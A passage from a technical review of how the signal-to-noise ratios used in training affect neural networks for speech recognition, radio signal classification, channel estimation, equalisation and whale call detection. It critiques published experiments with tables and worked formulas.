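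The combinations improved when Heymans and colleagues doubled the width of the network. The best one then reached 22.8%, against 23.2% for training at 15 dB alone. This fits the idea that varied training noise hurts a small network more than a large one, although the combination also had three times as much training data.

Valada and Burgard (2017), in *Deep Spatiotemporal Models for Robust Proprioceptive Terrain Classification*, built a network that recognises nine kinds of ground, such as grass, carpet and asphalt, from the sound of a robot's wheels. They describe training it both at a fixed SNR and at varying SNRs, which would allow a direct comparison, but they report results only for varying SNRs. Averaged over seven categories of background noise, this training raised accuracy over the clean-trained network from 60.9% to 98.0% at 0 dB and from 26.0% to 96.9% at −10 dB. Accuracy on recordings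 without added noise also rose slightly, from 99.0% to 99.7%, though some of that gain may come from longer training, because the noise-trained network started from the finished clean-trained one. The test noise came from the same collection as the training noise, which probably helps to explain the high accuracy at −10 dB.

### Large pretrained speech models

Developers now often start from a large model that has already learned from a huge amount of speech. This might make noise training unnecessary, but the results so far suggest otherwise. Pranida, Airlangga and colleagues (2025), in *ASR Under Noise*, adapted four sizes of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, to Javanese and Sundanese, with about 60 hours of speech for each language. They trained one version on clean speech and another on speech with background sounds at various SNRs, then tested both with kinds of sound that were absent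 from training. These are the word error rates for the largest model, in percent:

| Language and training | Clean | High SNR | Low SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sundanese, clean | 3.7 | 6.6 | 79.9 |
| Sundanese, noisy | 4.1 | 5.9 | 41.4 |
| Javanese, clean | 21.1 | 28.5 | 100.8 |
| Javanese, noisy | 22.5 | 27.1 | 115.0 |

In Sundanese, noise training nearly halved the error at low SNR. The medium-sized model's error fell even more, from 199.1% to 56.2%. In Javanese, the medium model's error fell from 225.4% to 111.9%, but the largest model and its faster variant got worse at low SNR. Noise training was better on average, as Pranida and colleagues conclude, but the exceptions are large. At low SNR in Javanese, all four models had error rates above 100% after either kind of training, so the comparison may depend mostly on how often each model inserted words that weren't spoken.

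Training with noise raised the error on clean speech in all eight comparisons, by 0.4 to 4.7 points. Pranida and colleagues prepared the noisy recordings before training, much like Braun and colleagues' fixed mix, so reusing the same noise could partly explain the increase. Remixing the recordings on every pass would be a fairly easy way to test this.

Large models also need noise training, or at least some adaptation, for tasks other than transcription. *Toward Noise-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports tests of three pretrained speech models as detectors of synthetic voices. Fine-tuning lowered the equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common) by about 10 to 15 points between 10 and 0 dB, and by much less on nearly clean recordings. The models used for comparison had frozen weights, so the gain combines the effects of learning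 the task and learning to cope with noise.

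## Radio signals: training at one, two or twenty signal-to-noise ratios

Radio engineers often simulate their training signals, so they know the exact SNR of every example and can choose which levels to keep. This makes it fairly easy to test how many levels a mixed training set needs. In the most thorough experiment, two levels did nearly as well as twenty, as long as neither was so noisy that the signal disappeared. In other radio experiments, a single level or a wide range worked best. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the levels tested, the number of examples at each level and the classifier's input.

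### Recognising how a signal carries data

A radio transmitter sends data by varying a steady wave, the carrier, according to a scheme called the modulation. Binary phase-shift keying (BPSK) switches the carrier between two phases and sends one bit at a time, while QPSK uses four phases and sends two bits at a time. QAM16 and QAM64 vary both amplitude and phase, giving 16 and 64 combinations that lie closer together and are easier to confuse in noise. Modulation classification means identifying the scheme from a short stretch of received signal. It is useful to a radio that shares a band with unknown transmitters, and to a military receiver listening to an adversary.

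The usual benchmark is RadioML, a family of largely simulated data sets. RadioML2016.10b has ten classes, eight digital and two analogue. Each example is 128 successive samples of two numbers each, so the input has 256 numbers. The simulation includes fading and imperfect hardware, and adds noise at one of 20 SNRs from −20 to 18 dB, in steps of 2 dB. The examples are divided equally among the classes and among the SNRs.

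At −20 dB the noise has 100 times the power of the signal, and even the recent network in *MCANet* (2025) is little more accurate than chance. Some errors remain at high SNR. In *Mixture-of-Experts Transformer for Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026), a network recognised fewer than half of the wide-band FM signals at 12 dB and misclassified many of the rest as AM. Both analogue classes carry recorded speech, so they may be hard to tell apart during pauses.

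### One level, two levels or all twenty

In *Fast Deep Learning for Automatic Modulation Classification*, Ramjee, Ju and colleagues (2019) wanted to shorten training so that a radio could retrain itself as conditions change. Their three networks were a ResNet, an LSTM (a recurrent network designed to keep information over long sequences) and a CLDNN, which combines convolutional layers with an LSTM layer. They first trained each network on half of RadioML2016.10b, with all 20 SNRs equally represented. At high SNR the ResNet and the LSTM reached about 92% accuracy and the CLDNN 88.5%.

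They then trained each network at one SNR at a time and tested it at all 20. Average accuracy was highest with training at 10 dB for the CLDNN, 8 dB for the ResNet and 4 dB for the LSTM. Training between −10 and 0 dB worked best for test signals in that range, but the networks did worse on cleaner signals. The networks learned almost nothing from training below −10 dB, and a ResNet trained only on very noisy signals scored around 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

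These results suggested combining one high level with one mildly low one. The pair of 18 and 0 dB gave the best average accuracy for the ResNet and the LSTM. For the ResNet, it was the best of the tested pairs at nearly every level from −6 to 18 dB. Ramjee and colleagues report that training on this pair gave similar accuracy across the test range to training on the full set, in about a tenth of the time. For the LSTM, one pass over the data took 23 seconds instead of 222.

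The time saving arises because two of the 20 levels contain a tenth of the examples. The accuracy is more surprising, because the networks had no training examples at the eight test levels between 0 and 18 dB. For a signal of power 1, the two training levels correspond to σ = 1 and σ = 0.13, a wide gap. The ImageNet network trained on clean photographs and σ = 0.5 seemed to do badly at noise levels between those two, though on a harsher test.

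Other pairs were less successful:

- 18 and 16 dB gave high accuracy only on high-SNR signals.
- −20 and 0 dB gave the ResNet high accuracy only around 0 dB, so half of its training data was practically wasted. The CLDNN kept an accuracy above 60% on clean signals with the same pair, though it too got worse as the SNR rose.
- 12 and 4 dB, chosen because both had done well alone, suited the LSTM at high SNR, where it lost less than 2% compared with full training.

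Ramjee and colleagues describe only about seven of the 190 pairs that twenty levels allow. Another pair, such as 14 and −2 dB, could well be better than 18 and 0 dB. The evidence for taking one level from each useful range is stronger than the evidence for those exact values.

### The same amount of data, concentrated or spread

The full training set has 20 times as many examples as any single SNR, so comparing the two does not separate the effect of mixing SNRs from the effect of having more data. Ramjee and colleagues therefore also compared two training sets of similar size. One contained 2.5% of the whole data set, all at the network's best single SNR. The other contained 3.125%, split equally among all 20 SNRs, so it was a quarter larger.

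At high test SNRs, the smaller, concentrated set gave higher accuracy for all three networks. A set concentrated at a suitable low SNR also gave higher accuracy on low-SNR tests. The spread set did better when the concentrated set's SNRs were far from the test SNRs, such as when a network trained at 8 or 10 dB was tested on very noisy signals. Ramjee and colleagues therefore recommend concentrating the data if you have a good estimate of the SNRs at which the classifier will operate, and spreading it if you don't.

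The rule is sensible, but the test makes spreading look worse than it is. A quarter of the spread set came from the five levels below −10 dB, where training was of almost no use. The spread set also had few examples per level. Wang, Ju and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Training of Deep Classifiers for Wireless Source Identification*, count 160,000 examples in the data set. By that count, the concentrated set had 4,000 examples at its one level, and the spread set had 250 at each level, or 25 per class. A set of the same size spread evenly from −6 to 18 dB would have had nearly 400 per level, and would be a better test of spreading for somebody who knows the signal is usable but doesn't know the SNR.

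### Choosing a specialist from an estimate of the SNR

Wang and colleagues extended the rule by training a separate specialist for each SNR level, assuming that the receiver can estimate the SNR of the incoming signal. They tested this on modulation classification and on channel identification, in which a network identifies which of 15 WiFi, Bluetooth or Zigbee channels a signal occupies. The specialist results in this table assume a perfect SNR estimate, and accuracy is averaged over all test levels.

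| Task | Training | Accuracy | Training time per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modulation | One specialist per SNR | 60.46% | 50 s |
| Modulation | One network, all SNRs | 63.00% | 1,320 s |
| Channel | One specialist per SNR | 90.19% | 34 s |
| Channel | One network, all SNRs | 89.69% | 264 s |

On modulation, the specialists did better than the mixed network at low SNRs and worse at high ones, and their average was 2.5 points lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that the specialists did better at low SNRs because a network trained on all levels concentrates on patterns that noisy signals don't show. The specialists probably did worse at high SNRs because each had only a twentieth of the data, whereas the mixed network could also learn from neighbouring levels. When Wang and colleagues cut the mixed network's training set to 12.5% of the data, still two and a half times as much as each specialist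 had, the mixed network did worse than the specialists at every test level.

Matched training is therefore more accurate here when data are limited, but less accurate at high SNR when the mixed network has 20 times as much data. This agrees with the small-budget results of Ramjee and colleagues, and makes it less likely that the variety of noise levels itself improved the mixed network's accuracy on clean signals.

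Training twenty specialists for modulation would also take about 990 seconds in total, less than training the one mixed network. For channel identification, the mixed network was faster to train, taking 264 seconds compared with the roughly 710 that 21 specialists would take.

In practice, SNR estimates will sometimes be wrong. Wang and colleagues tested specialists trained 2 or 4 dB above or below the true level and found that it was almost always better to train above it, on signals cleaner than the test signals. The threshold problem had the same asymmetry. The finding also held on RadioML2018.01A, a larger data set with 24 modulations and some signals recorded over the air. Errors in the estimate mattered less for channel identification.

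A study of radio fingerprinting, which is recognising an individual transmitter by small flaws in its hardware, seems to show the opposite. Gopalakrishnan, Cekic and Madhow (2019), in *Robust Wireless Fingerprinting via Complex-Valued Neural Networks*, trained a network to tell apart 100 aircraft transmitters. They sorted the recordings by their natural noise into low (below 2 dB), medium (2 to 5 dB) and high (above 5 dB) SNR. The table gives accuracy in percent. The paper reports no matched scores.

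| Training SNR | Test at low SNR | Test at medium SNR | Test at high SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | | 71.1 | 73.5 |
| Medium | 51.3 | | 81.7 |
| High | 32.3 | 68.9 | |

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues conclude that accuracy improves when the training signals are noisier than the test signals, perhaps because noise forces the network to learn more robust features. But most of that pattern comes from comparing accuracy across tests with different noise levels, and cleaner signals are easier to classify. Only the middle column compares training on signals noisier than the test signals with training on cleaner ones, and the noisier training scores 2.3 points higher. In the other two columns, the training level closer to the test level scores much higher.

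Their experiment with added noise supports the idea better. In the hardest case in the table, training at high SNR and testing at low SNR, adding Gaussian noise at 10 dB to the training signals raised accuracy from 32.3% to 43.3%. Also adding a little noise to the test signals, at 50 dB, raised it to 52.1%. On outdoor WiFi signals, however, adding noise at 20 dB to the training set alone reduced accuracy to 2.1%.

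### Choosing several levels for each test level

A specialist may work better when trained on a small group of levels instead of a single one. Wang and colleagues used a greedy search to choose a group for each target SNR. Starting with an empty training set, they tried adding each available level in turn, each time training a network and measuring its accuracy at the target SNR on separate examples. They kept the level that helped most, then repeated the process until the improvement was no more than about one point.

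For modulation, the search usually chose three to five of the 20 levels. Networks trained on the chosen levels matched or beat the network trained on all levels at every test SNR. For noisy targets, the search rarely chose much cleaner signals. At a target of 8 dB, adding examples at 10 dB removed most of the confusion between QAM16 and QAM64.

It is unclear whether that improvement came from the different noise level or from having twice as many examples, so more examples at 8 dB might have done the same. The networks also differed, since Wang and colleagues used a deeper ResNet for the chosen groups than for the single-level specialists. Choosing three levels takes at least 20 + 19 + 18 = 57 training runs for each target, so the method saves time only in later retraining with the levels already chosen.

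For very scarce data, Wang and colleagues tried a simpler form of local mixing. They trained three copies of the network on random samples from the test level and its two neighbours, then combined their predictions by vote. For channel identification at low SNR, this did noticeably better than one network trained on the same number of examples from the test level alone. Much of the improvement may come from the vote, because averaging several networks often helps even when their data come from one level.

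*AIMC-Spec* (2026), a newer benchmark covering 30 kinds of radar pulse, makes the basic comparison easier to repeat. It includes training on five SNRs together, from −6 to 6 dB, and on each one alone, with tests at every level.

### A failure at one level and a failure over a wide range

Two other studies of modulation classification appear to contradict each other. One found that training at 10 dB alone gave very poor results, and the other found that widening the range of signal-to-noise ratios used in training made the classifier worse.

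In *The Importance of Being Earnest*, de Vrieze, Simić and Mähönen (2018) recorded real transmissions in an office and sorted them into five classes. When they trained at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 dB together, average accuracy over those five levels was 97.9%. When they trained only at 10 dB, the average was 63.1%, with 60.5% at 5 dB and 57.2% at 20 dB. Training at any other single level gave similar results. Mixing therefore raised average accuracy by about 35 points, apparently with the same amount of training data, since their procedure uses 10,000 training signals per run.

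That is far worse than what Ramjee and colleagues found, where a network trained only at 10 dB did well on clean signals generally. The likely reason is that De Vrieze and colleagues gave their classifier 12 measurements of each signal instead of the signal itself. They used a linear support vector machine, which separates classes with flat boundaries. Ten of the measurements change with the SNR, and the classifier could not learn from examples at 10 dB alone how they shift at other levels.

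One of the measurements was an estimate of the SNR, which may have hurt accuracy instead of helping because of how it was rescaled. De Vrieze and colleagues rescaled each measurement by its average and spread in the training set. In a set recorded only at 10 dB, the SNR estimate hardly varies, so after rescaling a 20 dB signal lies far outside the training range, and even a small weight on that measurement could cause a wrong classification. This is a guess, but it would also explain why the average accuracy varied so much between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points compared with 0.2 for mixed training.

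De Vrieze and colleagues also blamed the measurements and expected a different classifier wouldn't change their overall conclusions. They didn't test a neural network on the raw signals, so their result is best read as a warning about inputs whose values depend on the noise level.

In the second study, *An Online Automatic Modulation Classification Scheme Based on Isolation Distributional Kernel* (2024), Li, Jiang and colleagues trained five classifiers, two of them neural networks, on 5,000 signals from RadioML2018.01A. Every classifier did worse when trained on SNRs from 0 to 20 dB than when trained on SNRs from 10 to 20 dB. Li and colleagues conclude that one can't simply train on all possible conditions.

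But Li and colleagues tested only from 10 to 20 dB. The narrow training set covered exactly that range, while about half of the wide set fell outside it. Since the two sets were the same size, the wide set had only about half as many examples at the tested levels. Training on it would probably have been more accurate for signals at 0 or 5 dB. Doubling the wide set to 10,000 signals improved accuracy, as one would expect if the shortage of relevant examples was the main problem. It would be more informative to compare that doubled set with the original narrow one, because the two would have about equal numbers of examples from 10 to 20 dB, but they discuss only the comparison between the two wide sets.

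On this reading, the two studies agree with the rule of Ramjee and colleagues. Training on a spread of noise levels worked better for De Vrieze and colleagues because they tested well outside the single training level. Li and colleagues tested inside a known range, so it worked better to concentrate the training on that range.

Li and colleagues also show that classifiers trained on a narrow range of noise levels can fail on cleaner signals. They trained five classifiers on simulated signals at 15 dB, and four were markedly less accurate at 20 dB than at 15 dB. One network began to mistake 8PSK, which uses eight phases, for a scheme that also varies the amplitude. The fifth classifier improved because it kept learning during the test, but this required the correct labels for each new batch, which many radios won't have.

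### Estimating what the channel did to a signal

Classifying modulation is only one use of neural networks in radio. A receiver also has to undo the effects of the channel, meaning everything that happens to the signal on its way from transmitter to receiver. For one frequency at one moment, the received value is

Y = H·X + N

where X is the transmitted value, H describes how the channel changed its strength and phase, and N is noise. A channel estimator works out H, so that the receiver can divide Y by it and recover X. This is estimation and not classification, because the output is a set of numbers instead of a class. The final score, though, is often the bit error rate, the share of bits that the receiver gets wrong.

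For communication between moving cars, researchers had usually trained neural-network channel estimators at SNRs of 30 or 40 dB, reasoning that the channel is easiest to learn when there is little noise. Ngorima, Helberg and Davel (2025), in *Neural Network-Based Vehicular Channel Estimation Performance*, tested this practice with five estimators and simulated cars travelling at 100 km/h. One training set had 18,000 frames at 40 dB. The other had 2,000 frames at each of nine SNRs from 0 to 40 dB, also 18,000 in total. They tuned each estimator's settings separately for each set, which makes this one of the fairer comparisons of mixed and single-level training.

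Mixing lowered the bit error rate for three estimators and raised it for the other two. Ngorima and colleagues write that the reason "remains unclear". There are two clues in their descriptions of the estimators and the settings they chose, shown in the table beside the results.

| Estimator | Averages its estimates over time | Training passes at 40 dB | Training passes on the mix | Effect of mixing |
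|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-Transformer | No | 200 | 110 | Better |
| TCN-DPA | No | 100 | 156 | Better |
| TRFI-MLP | No | 160 | 130 | Better |
| STA-MLP | Yes | 300 | 133 | Worse |
| LSTM-DPA-TA | Yes | 500 | 160 | Worse |

The first clue is that both estimators that got worse contain a fixed step that averages the channel estimate over time. In STA-MLP, the new estimate is

(1 − 1/α) · previous estimate + (1/α) · current measurement

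where α sets the amount of smoothing. If the errors in the measurements are independent, repeating this step reduces their power by a factor of 2α − 1, or 3 when α = 2. These estimators already suppress some of the noise without learning to, so noisy training examples have less to add. Consistent with this, both did relatively well from 0 to 10 dB when trained only at 40 dB. Mixing may then have hurt them because it left only 2,000 frames at 40 dB from which to learn the channel clearly.

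The second is training length. The two estimators that got worse also had their number of passes cut the most, to less than half. The tuning procedure chose these numbers, so more passes wouldn't necessarily have helped, and five estimators are too few to be sure. Network size doesn't explain the split, because STA-MLP and TRFI-MLP are both small, with at most 30 units in each hidden layer, and mixing had opposite effects on them.

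Ngorima and colleagues plot the bit error rates and describe the pattern, but don't list the values. The gains were largest around 10 dB for the CNN-Transformer and TCN-DPA, and close to zero from 30 to 40 dB. The losses were slight, and for LSTM-DPA-TA they were most noticeable around 20 to 25 dB. Of the five estimators, LSTM-DPA-TA performed best when all were trained at 40 dB, but the CNN-Transformer performed best when all were trained on the mix. Someone comparing network designs trained at a single signal-to-noise ratio could therefore choose the wrong one.

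A few well-chosen levels may again be enough. In *Deep OFDM Channel Estimation*, Jameel, Malhotra and colleagues (2024) trained an estimator on different subsets of six SNRs from −5 to 20 dB. Training only at levels above 5 dB improved results on clean signals but worsened them in strong noise, and training at 0 dB alone worked only near 0 dB. A mixture of 0, 10 and 15 dB, found with the greedy search of Wang and colleagues, did about as well as all six levels, and adding −5 dB didn't improve it. The agreement with the earlier work isn't fully independent, because Aly El Gamal is an author of all three papers.

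### Deciding which bits were sent

An equaliser removes the overlap between successive symbols. When it decides directly whether each symbol was +1 or −1, it is a classifier with two classes. Paul, Kalyani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Equalisers for Highly Compressed Faster-than-Nyquist Signalling*, built one for symbols deliberately sent so fast that they overlap. They trained LSTM networks at SNRs of 6, 9 and 12 dB, and another on a range from 6 to 12 dB (one of their tables gives the upper limit as 15 dB).

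The network trained at 6 dB did well in strong noise but failed at high SNR, and the one trained at 12 dB had the opposite problem. Paul and colleagues call 9 dB the "sweet spot". The network trained at that level was somewhat worse than the 6 dB network in strong noise and about as good as the 12 dB network on clean signals. The network trained on the whole range did worse than these single-level networks at almost every test level, though it remained usable throughout. So training at 9 dB alone worked better than training on the mix, even for a receiver that has to work across the range.

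Paul and colleagues also show the error rates of these networks only as curves, but a simpler case gives an idea of the numbers. For two-valued symbols with no overlap, the lowest possible bit error rate is

Q(√(2 · SNR))

where the SNR is the ratio of energy per bit to noise density (Eb/N0), not in decibels, and Q is the Gaussian tail probability from the threshold problem. This is 0.24% at 6 dB, 0.0034% at 9 dB and 0.0000009% at 12 dB. In 20 million training symbols, noise would push about 48,000 across the decision boundary at 6 dB, about 670 at 9 dB, and most likely none at 12 dB. Overlap raises all of these rates, but the trend is the same. At 12 dB the network has few difficult examples from which to learn exactly where the boundary lies, while at 6 dB the noise hides much of the pattern of overlap.

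The reason the mix did worse is less obvious. Under Gaussian noise, the most likely sequence of symbols is the one whose noise-free signal is closest to the received signal, whatever the noise level. The best decision on each single symbol can depend on the noise level, but at high SNR it is nearly always the same as the symbol in the most likely sequence. In principle, then, one rule should work well over much of the range. The mixed network probably did worse because of how it learned, for example because the noisier examples dominated its training loss, and not because of an unavoidable compromise between noise levels.

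*Spiking Neural Network Decision Feedback Equalization* (2022) also supports training at a single level. Its equalisers, which use networks that communicate in brief pulses, worked at all test levels after training at one. In two settings, a network trained at 11 or 15 dB did better than a group of networks trained at different levels. So even when the SNR is known, training at that SNR isn't always best, because another level may provide more useful examples.

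*Communication Algorithms via Deep Learning* (2018) turns this into a rule for decoders, the part of a receiver that uses redundant bits to correct errors. For codes that send two bits for every bit of message, it recommends

training SNR = the lower of the test SNR and 0 dB

The limit comes from information theory. For reliable communication over a noisy channel, the largest share of transmitted bits that can be message bits is ½ log₂(1 + SNR), which equals one half when the SNR is 1, or 0 dB. At SNRs well above that limit, a good decoder makes perhaps one error in a million bits, so matched training would provide hardly any examples that are difficult to decode.

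Mixed training has a similar difficulty at high SNR. *SICNN* (2023), which studies another kind of equaliser, reports that the limits of the SNR range used in training strongly affect performance. Even with carefully chosen limits, the bit error rate can stop falling as the SNR rises. The paper keeps the range but uses evenly spaced SNRs instead of random ones and selects training examples more strictly. These changes considerably improved the results at high SNR.

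The best signal-to-noise ratios for training also depend on whether the data carries an error-correcting code. In *Neural Network Approaches for Data Estimation in Unique Word OFDM Systems* (2022), a network trained only at 1.5 dB came close to the lowest possible error rate on coded data. Without the code, the same type of network did distinctly worse when trained at 1.5 dB than when trained on a range from 1 to 9 dB.

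## Whale calls: training sets of equal size that differ only in noise level

Biologists who record whales can't choose a call's SNR the way radio engineers can with a simulated signal, because it depends on the whale's distance and the noise in the sea at that moment. In *Do Bioacoustic Foundation Models Hear Through the Noise?*, Jean-Labadye, Farrugia and colleagues (2026) sorted labelled calls by their natural SNR, then trained detectors on faint calls, medium calls, loud calls and a mixture of all three. The four training sets were the same size, which makes the comparison unusually clean. The mixture beat the average of the three single levels but not the best of them.

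### The recordings and the four training sets

The recordings come from an underwater microphone moored off the Kerguelen Plateau in the Southern Ocean. They are part of a public library described in *An open access dataset for developing automated detectors* (Miller, Stafford and colleagues, 2021). One analyst marked the blue and fin whale calls in 200 hours of recordings from 2014 and 200 from 2015, spread over each year. The analyst marked them on spectrograms, which are pictures of sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other.

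Jean-Labadye and colleagues cut these hours into 5-second segments, each overlapping the next by half. The task is to decide whether a segment contains a call of any of seven types. They measured the SNR of each call as

SNR in dB = 10 log₁₀((power during the call − noise power) / standard deviation of noise power)

with the noise taken from a few seconds before the call. Most definitions divide by the noise power itself, so these values aren't comparable with the SNRs of speech or radio signals. The researchers set the boundaries at −8.66 and −4.01 dB, which puts a third of the segments with calls in each band. At those boundaries, the call adds 0.14 and 0.40 times the standard deviation of the noise power.

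Each training set had 6,996 segments with a call and 6,996 without. In the mixed set, 2,332 of the segments with a call came from each band. The segments without calls came from a common pool, and the researchers balanced the call types across the sets.

The detectors used four "foundation models", large networks already trained on many kinds of sound so that others can reuse them. Two came from the Earth Species Project, which applies AI to animal communication, and two from Google. Only one of the four had learned mostly from underwater recordings. Jean-Labadye and colleagues kept the networks frozen. Each network turned a segment into a list of numbers z₁, z₂ and so on, and training adjusted only the weights of a linear classifier on top:

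score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

They trained each classifier five times on different portions of the training data.

### Average precision when calls are rare

Jean-Labadye and colleagues report that 96% of segments of underwater sound contain no whale call, although the counts for their test sets, 2,187 with a call and 36,187 without, come to 94.3%. Plain accuracy would be misleading because a detector that never reported a call would be right about 94% of the time. Hildebrand, Frasier and colleagues (2022) make the same point in *Performance metrics for marine mammal signal detection and classification* and describe two better measures. Recall is the share of real calls that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real calls.

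Both depend on how high a score must be to count as a detection. Average precision (AP) combines all the possible thresholds. Sort the segments from the highest score to the lowest, and let Pᵢ and Rᵢ be the precision and recall if the detector reports the first i segments. Then

AP = Σᵢ (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) Pᵢ

Recall rises only at a real call, so AP is the average of the precision at each real call in the list. For example, if ten segments include two calls, ranked first and fourth, the precisions are 1 and 2/4, and AP is 0.75.

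A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of segments that contain calls, which is 0.057 on these test sets. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain the random baseline in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*.

The researchers balanced the training sets but kept the natural proportions in the test sets, because precision depends heavily on how common calls are. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the calls and gives a false alarm on 10% of the other segments. On a balanced test set, 89% of its detections would be real. On these test sets, only 33% would be, and anyone who ran the detector on a year of recordings would have to sort through the false alarms.

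### What each classifier scored

The best of the four models was one from the Earth Species Project, called esp-effnet. Averaged over all training and test levels, its AP was 0.017 above the second-best model and 0.062 above the worst. The text of the paper gives eleven of its sixteen scores:

| Training calls | Test: low SNR | Test: medium SNR | Test: high SNR | Test: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
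| Low SNR | 0.115 | | 0.180 | |
| Medium SNR | 0.107 | | | |
| High SNR | 0.094 | 0.129 | 0.421 | 0.200 |
| Mixed | 0.105 | 0.137 | 0.382 | 0.195 |

Matched training gives the highest score in each of the first three columns, but on the mixed test, the classifier trained on loud calls does slightly better than the one trained on the mixture.

Training on loud calls transfers poorly to faint ones, as Jean-Labadye and colleagues emphasise, but training on faint calls transfers even worse to loud ones. With the chance level subtracted, the classifier trained on loud calls keeps about 64% of the matched score on faint calls, while the one trained on faint calls keeps only 34% of the matched score on loud calls. Faint calls may give the classifier too little information to find a good boundary, as very noisy signals did in the radio experiments.

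The scores are low even with matched training, and the best score on faint calls is only twice the chance level. Noise is probably only part of the reason. The analyst worked with frequencies below 125 Hz, while the best model takes audio sampled 16,000 times a second, which covers frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. The calls occupy less than 2% of that range, and a network trained largely on birds and other land animals may represent such low frequencies poorly.

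The task is also hard for detectors built for it. Parcerisas, Jean-Labadye and colleagues, in *BioDCASE*, report on a 2025 competition that used the whole library and tested detectors at sites or in years absent from training. The best of 12 entries had an F-score of 0.5 out of 1, which isn't directly comparable with AP.

### Beating the average and beating the best

Jean-Labadye and colleagues write in their abstract that mixing noise levels shifts performance towards faint calls without improving it overall. This seems to conflict with their results section, where they write that training on a range of SNRs improves generalisation overall, by 0.022.

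Both are correct, because they compare the mixture with different baselines. The gain of 0.022 is over the mean of the three single-level classifiers, averaged across the four models and all the test sets. The mixture shows no such gain over the best single level. With esp-effnet, the classifier trained on loud calls averages 0.211 over the four tests, and the mixed one averages 0.205. The researchers had expected the mixture to generalise better than any single level, but it didn't for their best model.

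Where mixing appears to help also depends on what it is compared with. Compared with training on loud calls, the mixture gains 0.011 on faint calls and 0.008 on medium ones, and loses 0.039 on loud ones. Compared with the average of the three classifiers trained at a single level, mixing gains this model nothing on faint calls, where both scores are 0.105. Much of the gain over that average probably comes from loud calls, where the mixture scores 0.382 and the classifier trained on faint calls lowers the average by scoring only 0.180.

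The average of the three bands is a weak baseline, because biologists are unlikely to choose a band at random. Public archives of animal sound consist largely of close, clear recordings, so training on loud calls is closer to what people would do by default. Loud calls are also the best single level to train on here.

Whether training on the mixture is better than training on loud calls depends on how many of the calls to be detected are faint. If we average the scores in the first three columns, giving faint and medium calls equal weight, the mixture scores higher when fewer than about a fifth of the calls are loud. This is only a rough guide, because AP on a combined test isn't the average of the separate APs. A third of the labelled calls at Kerguelen are loud by construction. The mixed test has the same proportions, so it is the most realistic of the four tests if the labels are complete.

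The gain of 0.022 was extremely consistent across the five repetitions, and the researchers report a statistical test for it. But any two repetitions share three quarters of their training data and use the same test sets, so their consistency is little evidence that the gain would be the same at another site.

Using training sets of equal size helps isolate the effect of varied noise levels, but it is less relevant to somebody building a detector. Together, the three single-level sets contain 20,988 training segments with calls. A biologist who had labelled all of these would have no reason to discard two thirds, but Jean-Labadye and colleagues didn't test training on all of them. Having a third as many loud examples may also partly explain why the mixture did worse on loud calls. Training on only 2,332 loud calls would show how much of the difference this explains.

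### A linear classifier and overlapping segments

A linear classifier can adapt only in a limited way to the noise in each segment. If one of the numbers from the frozen network indicates the noise level, the classifier can use it to raise or lower the score. But it can't give the other numbers different weights in quiet and noisy segments, as a more flexible network could. Some of the compromise between faint and loud calls may therefore come from using a linear classifier rather than from mixing noise levels.

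Jean-Labadye and colleagues chose a linear classifier because they wanted to measure how good the networks' representations were, and a more powerful classifier could have made up for poor ones. The advantage of matched training suggests that the numbers the frozen network produces change noticeably with the noise, although a network that flexible might have produced numbers that hardly change. Retraining the whole network on the same four sets would show how much of the compromise remains.

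The linear classifier probably isn't the only reason that the training SNR matters. Félix Michaud, Jérôme Sueur, Frédéric Sèbe and colleagues studied the same issue in *Acoustic detection of a nocturnal bird with deep learning* (December 2025), using recordings made on land and models built for the task. According to Jean-Labadye and colleagues, that study found that shifting the SNR distribution of the training set changed how well a model generalised. Jean-Labadye and colleagues wanted to find out whether foundation models, which supposedly generalise better, do so in underwater noise. The two studies differ in habitat, species and type of model, so their agreement is some evidence that the effect is general, but it doesn't show whether a mixture beats the best single level.

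Overlapping segments may exaggerate the benefit of matched training. A single call usually appears in at least two segments, and these normally have the same SNR. Hildebrand and colleagues warn against putting calls from one encounter with an animal in both the training and test sets, because this artificially improves the results. The Kerguelen paper doesn't mention a rule for keeping such segments together. Without one, many test segments would have had a near-copy in the matched training set, fewer in the mixed set and almost none in the others. The low scores suggest the classifiers didn't gain much from these near-copies, but any gain would favour the pattern the paper reports.

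### Faint calls that nobody labelled

Faint calls are harder for networks to detect and for people to label. Jean-Labadye and colleagues reviewed some of their models' most confident detections, and several that had counted as false alarms looked like calls the analyst hadn't marked.

Other researchers have found the same problem. *Extensive data engineering to the rescue* reports that a substantial number of the apparent false alarms from a detector for katydids (insects related to crickets) were faint calls that the analysts had missed or left unlabelled. In *Deep learning algorithm outperforms experienced human observer*, Miller, Madhusudhana and colleagues (2023) found that a network did better than the human analyst on one type of blue whale call.

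Missing labels can lower AP a great deal. Suppose the analyst had marked only half of the calls in a test set, chosen at random. A perfect detector would rank all the calls above all the other segments, but half of its top detections would count as false alarms, so its AP would be about 0.5.

Missing labels also affect the comparison between training sets. A classifier trained partly on faint calls will tend to score unlabelled faint calls higher than one trained only on loud calls would, so it is penalized more for finding them. The true advantage of the mixture on faint calls may therefore be larger than 0.011. Missing labels would also mean that loud calls make up less than a third of all calls. The mixture starts to perform better when that share falls to a fifth, but for the share to be that low, the analyst would have to have missed about 40% of all calls, none of them loud.

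For the two Kerguelen years, the library by Miller and colleagues lists 14,364 calls of the seven types and 6,205 "unidentified" sounds. Some of the unidentified sounds may not be whales, but others are calls that the analyst couldn't assign to either blue or fin whales. These should count as calls in a test of whether any whale is calling. Jean-Labadye and colleagues don't mention how they treated the unidentified sounds. If segments with these calls went into the common pool of segments without calls, they would introduce labelling errors into both training and testing.

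Better labels now exist for some recordings. The Australian Antarctic Division's *AAS 4636 Common Ground Annotated Acoustic Dataset* (2026) covers one kind of Antarctic blue whale call at another site, labelled by several observers with a procedure for settling their disagreements. Repeating the comparison on such data would help separate the effect of noise from the effect of missing labels.

### Easy, borderline and hopeless examples

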